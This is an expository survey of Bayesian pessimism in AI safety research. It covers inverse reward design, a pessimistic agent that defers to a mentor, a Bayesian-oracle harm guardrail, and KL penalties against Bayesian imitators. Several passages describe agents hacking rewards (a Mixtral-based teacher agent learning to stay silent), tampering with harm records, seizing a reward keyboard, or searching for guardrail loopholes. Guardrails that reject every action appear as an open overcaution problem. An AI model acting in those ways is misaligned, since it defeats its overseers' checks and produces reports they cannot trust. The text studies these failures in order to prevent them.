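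### Inferring the intended reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to reward functions. It treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what she wants, not as the definition of what she wants. In the main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain no lava, so she doesn't think to penalize it, and a robot that optimizes her reward function as written may drive straight through it.

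Their rewards are linear. A path ξ earns wᵀφ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists features such as the number of grass cells crossed and w lists their weights. If the designer's true weights are w, the method assumes that she writes down the weights w̃ with a probability that is higher the larger this quantity is:

exp(β wᵀφ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average of the features over the paths that w̃ produces on the training maps, and β reflects how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over w. No path on the training maps crosses lava, so the weight on lava drops out of the formula, and its posterior equals its prior. The robot is therefore very uncertain about lava but fairly sure about grass.

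Averaging the reward over the posterior would discard this information, because the average of several linear rewards is the linear reward with the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample weights from the posterior and choose the path whose worst-case reward across the samples is highest. Suppose a shortcut across one lava cell saves 3 points and the sampled weights for lava are −10, 0 and 10. The shortcut gains 3 points on average but loses 7 in the worst case, so the robot goes around the lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the sampled weights, which is also what an uncertainty penalty does.

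The experiments used small simulated maps in which 5 percent of the cells were lava. In the harder version, the robot saw only 50 noisy numbers for each cell instead of its terrain type. The cautious robot still entered the lava less often than the literal one, although it had no lava detector. It did much worse when the designer's reward depended on a terrain classifier, which sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

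The study reports experiments but does not prove any limit on harm. It also notes that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving this problem.

### Why a worst-case score can survive any search

Planning for the worst case has an advantage that averaging lacks. Let r_h(x) be the value of option x according to hypothesis h, and let L(x) be the lowest of these values over all plausible hypotheses. If the true value r* is among them, then L(x) ≤ r*(x) for every x. Suppose the agent chooses the option x̂ with the highest L, and x₀ is any other option. Then

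r*(x̂) ≥ L(x̂) ≥ L(x₀)

If the hypotheses agree about some familiar option x₀, L(x₀) is its true value, and the agent's choice is at least as good. Searching more options can only raise L(x̂), so the guarantee can only improve. For the reward-model ensembles, by contrast, Afrin and Shihab's upper bound on the overstatement grew with the number of candidates.

An uncertainty penalty gives the same protection if λu(x) is at least as large as the error in the predicted score at every x the agent could choose. In a linear model with a Gaussian posterior, the required λ depends on the number of features. With one feature, λ = 1.96 bounds the error at every input with 95 percent posterior probability. With 50 features, the same coverage requires a λ of about 8.2, because the agent can search for the direction in which the model's error is largest relative to its uncertainty. A λ that is large enough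 for inputs chosen in advance may therefore be much too small for inputs found by search.

### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) extended worst-case planning to an agent that acts over a long time in a world it doesn't fully understand. The agent's hypotheses are world models, which give the probability of each observation and reward after any history of actions. The agent collects these models, starting with the most probable, until their total posterior probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the collected models.

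Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can let a mentor, such as a human expert, choose an action. It is more likely to defer to the mentor when its posterior suggests that the mentor could earn much more reward, and it always defers when every policy is worth zero in the worst case.

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

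1 − (1 − β) / (c w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world model μ, and c compares it with the prior of a second model, μ_E. This second model is identical to μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, but its set of models must be rich enough to include μ_E.

The proof uses the fact that μ and μ_E make the same predictions until E happens. No observation before then can change the ratio of their probabilities, so the posterior probability of μ_E stays at c times that of μ. As long as the posterior probability of μ_E is more than 1 − β, the agent must include μ_E among its models. Any action that causes E is then worth zero in the worst case, so the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor.

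It remains to show that the posterior probability of the truth is unlikely to fall too far. Write ξ(z) for the probability of the next observation z, averaged over all the models. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of μ after z is w(μ)μ(z)/ξ(z). If z really comes from μ, the average of one over this posterior is

Σ μ(z) · ξ(z) / (w(μ) μ(z)) = Σ ξ(z) / w(μ) ≤ 1 / w(μ)

where the sums run over the observations that are possible under μ. One over the posterior therefore never rises on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, so the posterior of the truth has at most a probability δ of ever falling to δ times its prior or below. Setting δ = (1 − β)/(c w(μ)) gives the theorem.

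This calculation holds whatever action the agent takes before each observation, so the theorem holds however hard the agent optimizes. The agent can't systematically mislead its own posterior by choosing which experiments to run.

The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If the true model has a prior probability of 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99 percent guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter note that having the agent watch the mentor for a long time before taking over would raise the probability of the true model.

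They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero, though they give no rate for either. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. The agent comes to choose heads more than half the time, so pessimism doesn't limit it to copying the mentor. But for any rich set of models, nobody can compute what this agent would do.

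### A limit on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same property of the posterior to build a guardrail, a separate check that rejects risky actions whatever system proposes them. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It rejects an action if the probability of harm exceeds a threshold under any of the theories kept.

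If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

at every time and for every possible action. The table gives an invented example with α = 0.05.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Fraction of the total so far | Kept? | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
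| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | Yes | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | Yes | 0.002 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes | 0.40 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | No | 0.90 |

The probability of harm averaged over the posterior is 5 percent, so a guardrail that compares this average with a 10 percent threshold would allow the action. The cautious guardrail uses theory C's figure of 40 percent and rejects the action. If theory D is true, even the cautious guardrail underestimates the risk, and only a smaller α would correct this.

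The limit covers every action at once. When the truth is among the theories kept, the guardrail doesn't underestimate the risk of any action, so an agent can't get around the limit by searching for an exception.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated game in which an agent chooses repeatedly among ten options. Each option's average reward depends on its ten yes-or-no features and on ten unknown weights, each 0 or 1. The game "explodes" and ends if a reward exceeds a limit, so options with high rewards are dangerous. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every option, so the agent had few explosions but earned little reward. With an α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. For values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the posterior.

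The theorem applies only at the cautious end of this range. There are 1,024 possible lists of weights, all equally likely at the start, so a guarantee with 90 percent confidence requires an α below about 0.0001. When α is above about 0.001, the theorem gives no guarantee. With large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of options that had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion.

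### Real harm and recorded harm

Some concepts remain indistinguishable no matter how many examples the designer gives. Taylor and colleagues imagine training a system to put food in a room, using readings from a camera and a scale, and labels from people. An object that looks and weighs like a sandwich but isn't food would fool the camera, the scale, and the people. The training data fit "put food in the room" and "make the sensors and people report food" equally well.

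Bengio and colleagues analyse the same ambiguity for harm. One theory predicts whether harm occurs, and another predicts whether anyone records it. As long as the recording works, the two make identical predictions, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays the same. With a small enough α, the guardrail is very likely to keep both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper. If an agent succeeded, the false records would count as evidence against the true theory.

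Cohen and Hutter make a similar but informal argument about an agent whose operators reward it by typing a number. The agent considers one model in which the reward is whatever number someone types and another in which it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right, while a pessimistic agent that keeps both models would expect little reward from doing so. Cohen and Hutter caution that people should take the worrying argument more seriously than the reassuring one in such cases.

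### A straight line beyond its data

All these guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses is true. A small regression problem shows what can happen when none of them is. An agent chooses a number x between −10 and 10 to make the outcome y as high as possible. It has seen 1,000 data points spread evenly from −1 to 1. In that range, y rises by 1 for each unit of x, with noise of variance 1. The agent doesn't know that beyond x = 1, y falls by 10 for each further unit.

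The agent assumes a straight line through zero, y = θx plus noise, with a prior of mean 0 and variance 1 for the slope θ. The squares of the x values add up to about 334, so the posterior for θ has

precision = 1 + 334 = 335

mean = 334/335 = 0.997

standard deviation = 1/√335 = 0.055

The uncertainty of the prediction at x is 0.055|x|, and the penalized score for positive x is

0.997x − λ(0.055x) = (0.997 − 0.055λ)x

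This is also a straight line, so no value of λ makes the agent stop at x = 1. If λ is below about 18, the score keeps rising and the agent goes to x = 10, where it predicts a value of about 10 but the true value is −89. If λ is above that, the score falls from the start, so the agent stays at x = 0 and misses the gain it could safely have had.

The estimated uncertainty grows with distance from the data, but far too slowly, because the model allows only one kind of error, a wrong slope. Collecting more data from the same range makes this worse. With 100,000 points, the standard deviation falls to 0.0055, and λ would have to exceed about 180 to hold the agent back. Planning for the worst case fails in the same way, because every plausible line slopes upwards.

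Now let the line bend at x = 1 by adding the term b·max(0, x − 1), where b has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. None of the data lie beyond 1, so the posterior for b is the same as its prior. For x above 1, the uncertainty becomes

u(x) = √( (0.055x)² + 100(x − 1)² )

It now rises by nearly 10 for each unit beyond the data, while the predicted score rises by only 1. The results for different models and penalty weights are:

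| Model | λ | Chosen x | Predicted value | Uncertainty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 10 | 9.97 | 0.55 | −89 |
| Straight line | 10 | 10 | 9.97 | 0.55 | −89 |
| Straight line | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Line with possible bend | 1 | 1.0005 | 1.00 | 0.055 | 0.995 |

With the bend in the model, the agent does well without a carefully tuned penalty, since any λ between about 0.11 and 18 keeps it close to x = 1. The model's mean estimate of the bend is zero, so it doesn't predict the collapse, but its uncertainty is wide enough to include the true change in slope, −11.

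Including a bend in the model doesn't protect the agent if the prior makes the bend too small. With a standard deviation of 0.01 for b, the agent would again go to x = 10 unless λ exceeded about 18. The bend must also be in the right place. If the model allowed one only at x = 2, the agent would go to about 2, where the true value is −9. And if y had kept rising beyond 1, the protection would have made the agent miss a gain of about 9.

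### Hypotheses broad enough to contain the truth

A modeller working with a single variable can easily allow for surprises outside the data. A Gaussian process with a radial basis function kernel, for example, does so automatically. Allowing for a factor that nobody thought to measure is harder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of using red, green and blue colour values to describe the terrain to their robot. Probably no linear function of those three values comes close to the true reward, so the posterior would be spread over the wrong hypotheses.

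When no hypothesis is correct, a Bayesian learner may never settle on one. Bengio and colleagues consider a learner that observes tosses of a fair coin but gives equal prior probability to two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability p and one with probability 1 − p. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first by p/(1 − p), and each tail divides them by the same factor, which is 9 when p = 0.9. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, so the odds favour one of the two wrong hypotheses by about 3.5 billion to one. If the tosses continue forever, the learner will become almost certain of one hypothesis and then the other, infinitely often.

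Taylor and colleagues discuss a version of KWIK learning that tolerates some misspecification, but even for linear hypotheses, the number of questions it asks people may grow exponentially with the number of variables. They suggest that an ideal learner would notice patterns in the world that none of its hypotheses can model well, and flag its own predictions as unreliable. In the regression example, the learner would find no such pattern, because the straight line fits all 1,000 points.

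One theoretical answer, the idea behind Solomonoff induction, is to include every hypothesis that a computer program can express, with a prior of 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits. No real computer can do this exactly. The truth then has a positive prior as long as it is computable, but that prior may be tiny. If the shortest program for the truth has 1,000 bits, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α in Bengio and colleagues' theorem must be smaller still.

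A set of theories that broad can make the guardrail useless. A theory that agrees with the true one up to now but predicts disaster from the next action fits all the past data, and its program may be only slightly longer than the true theory's. If the guardrail keeps this theory, it rejects every action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. Without a remedy, a designer who reduces the risk of excluding the true theory increases the risk that the agent does nothing.

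### When the posterior is only an approximation

The theorems also assume that the agent computes its posterior exactly. In practice it would have to use samples or a simplified posterior, which can miss improbable but important hypotheses. Suppose only 1 percent of the posterior gives lava a heavy penalty. A sample of 100 reward functions has a 37 percent chance of containing none of these hypotheses, and an ensemble of five has a 95 percent chance. Lava then looks harmless even in the worst case in the sample. A larger ensemble doesn't help if all its members miss the same hypothesis, as the reward models did with their shared errors.

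Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encountered a form of this problem when they found that choosing the worst sampled reward function for a whole path worked less well than choosing it separately at each step. They suspected that the whole-path version needs a single sample that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain, while the per-step version needs only one pessimistic sample for each kind. Taking the worst case at each step made the robot more cautious than any single reward function would justify, but it compensated for the small number of samples.

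Bengio and colleagues expect the set of cautious theories to be much harder to approximate than the posterior. They propose training a neural network to estimate the probabilities quickly. That would bring back the original difficulty, since the agent could search for actions whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find such loopholes. Their theorem limits the risk according to the exact posterior and doesn't account for errors in the network.

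### Staying close to a Bayesian imitator

A designer can also try to keep an agent safe by penalizing it for departing from trusted behaviour. Training a language model with a KL penalty does this, using the original model as the reference. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found that the penalty can fail when the reference is a Bayesian imitator, a model that has learned to predict what trusted people would do. It can fail even if the imitator's posterior is exact and the truth is among its hypotheses.

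A properly uncertain imitator gives some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take. Suppose it gives 1 percent to such an action in a new situation. An agent that takes the action with certainty then adds only ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to its KL divergence from the imitator, even though its divergence from the people themselves would be infinite.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this loophole can allow almost any behaviour. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, so its hypotheses are programs that predict the people's actions. Each program has a modified version that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event E, then pursues the agent's reward as effectively as possible. The modified version needs Δ extra bits, mainly to describe E, the reward and a search for a good policy.

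Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their probabilities. The modified program keeps at least 2^−Δ times the probability of the original. When E happens, at least that fraction of the imitator's prediction comes from programs that pursue the reward, and the agent can pursue it too with a total KL divergence of at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. Δ is small if E and the reward are simple to describe, and it doesn't depend on how long the agent acts.

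More training data helps very little. As data accumulates, the simplest event that has yet to happen becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The proof uses the same construction as Cohen and Hutter's theorem but reaches the opposite result. In both, a hypothesis that matches the truth until E keeps its share of the posterior. The pessimistic agent avoids E because this hypothesis predicts zero reward afterwards, whereas the agent with the KL penalty can exploit E because the hypothesis makes reckless behaviour look like something the people might do.

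Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in 2024 with the openly available language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when another program rated the student's replies as positive. Mixtral wrote the student's replies, and the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, and silence let the agent fit many replies into one conversation. The agent used most of its KL allowance in the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted further silence. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent less consistently.

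GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the unmodified model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent. Roughly speaking, a 10-nat limit lets the agent do something that the reference model would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. The experiment supports their claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. However, Mixtral is not an exact Bayesian imitator, and they acknowledge that they did not test whether behaviour is simple because it maximizes reward.

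The proposed remedy is to replace the average over hypotheses with the minimum. Suppose three plausible and equally probable models of the people give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The ordinary imitator uses the average, 0.13, so an agent that always takes the action has a KL divergence of about 2 nats from it. The pessimistic imitator uses the minimum, 0, so no agent with a finite KL divergence from it can take the action. If the true model of the people is among the plausible ones, the minimum is never higher than the true probability, so staying close to the pessimistic imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the people themselves.

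These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda introduced this imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) and proved that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over all steps, is finite. The probability of asking must therefore approach zero, but the number of questions may still grow without limit. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem and would mean about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

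Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build the pessimistic imitator. They suggest that an ensemble might be a step towards it, but they are reluctant to endorse using one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant part of the posterior.
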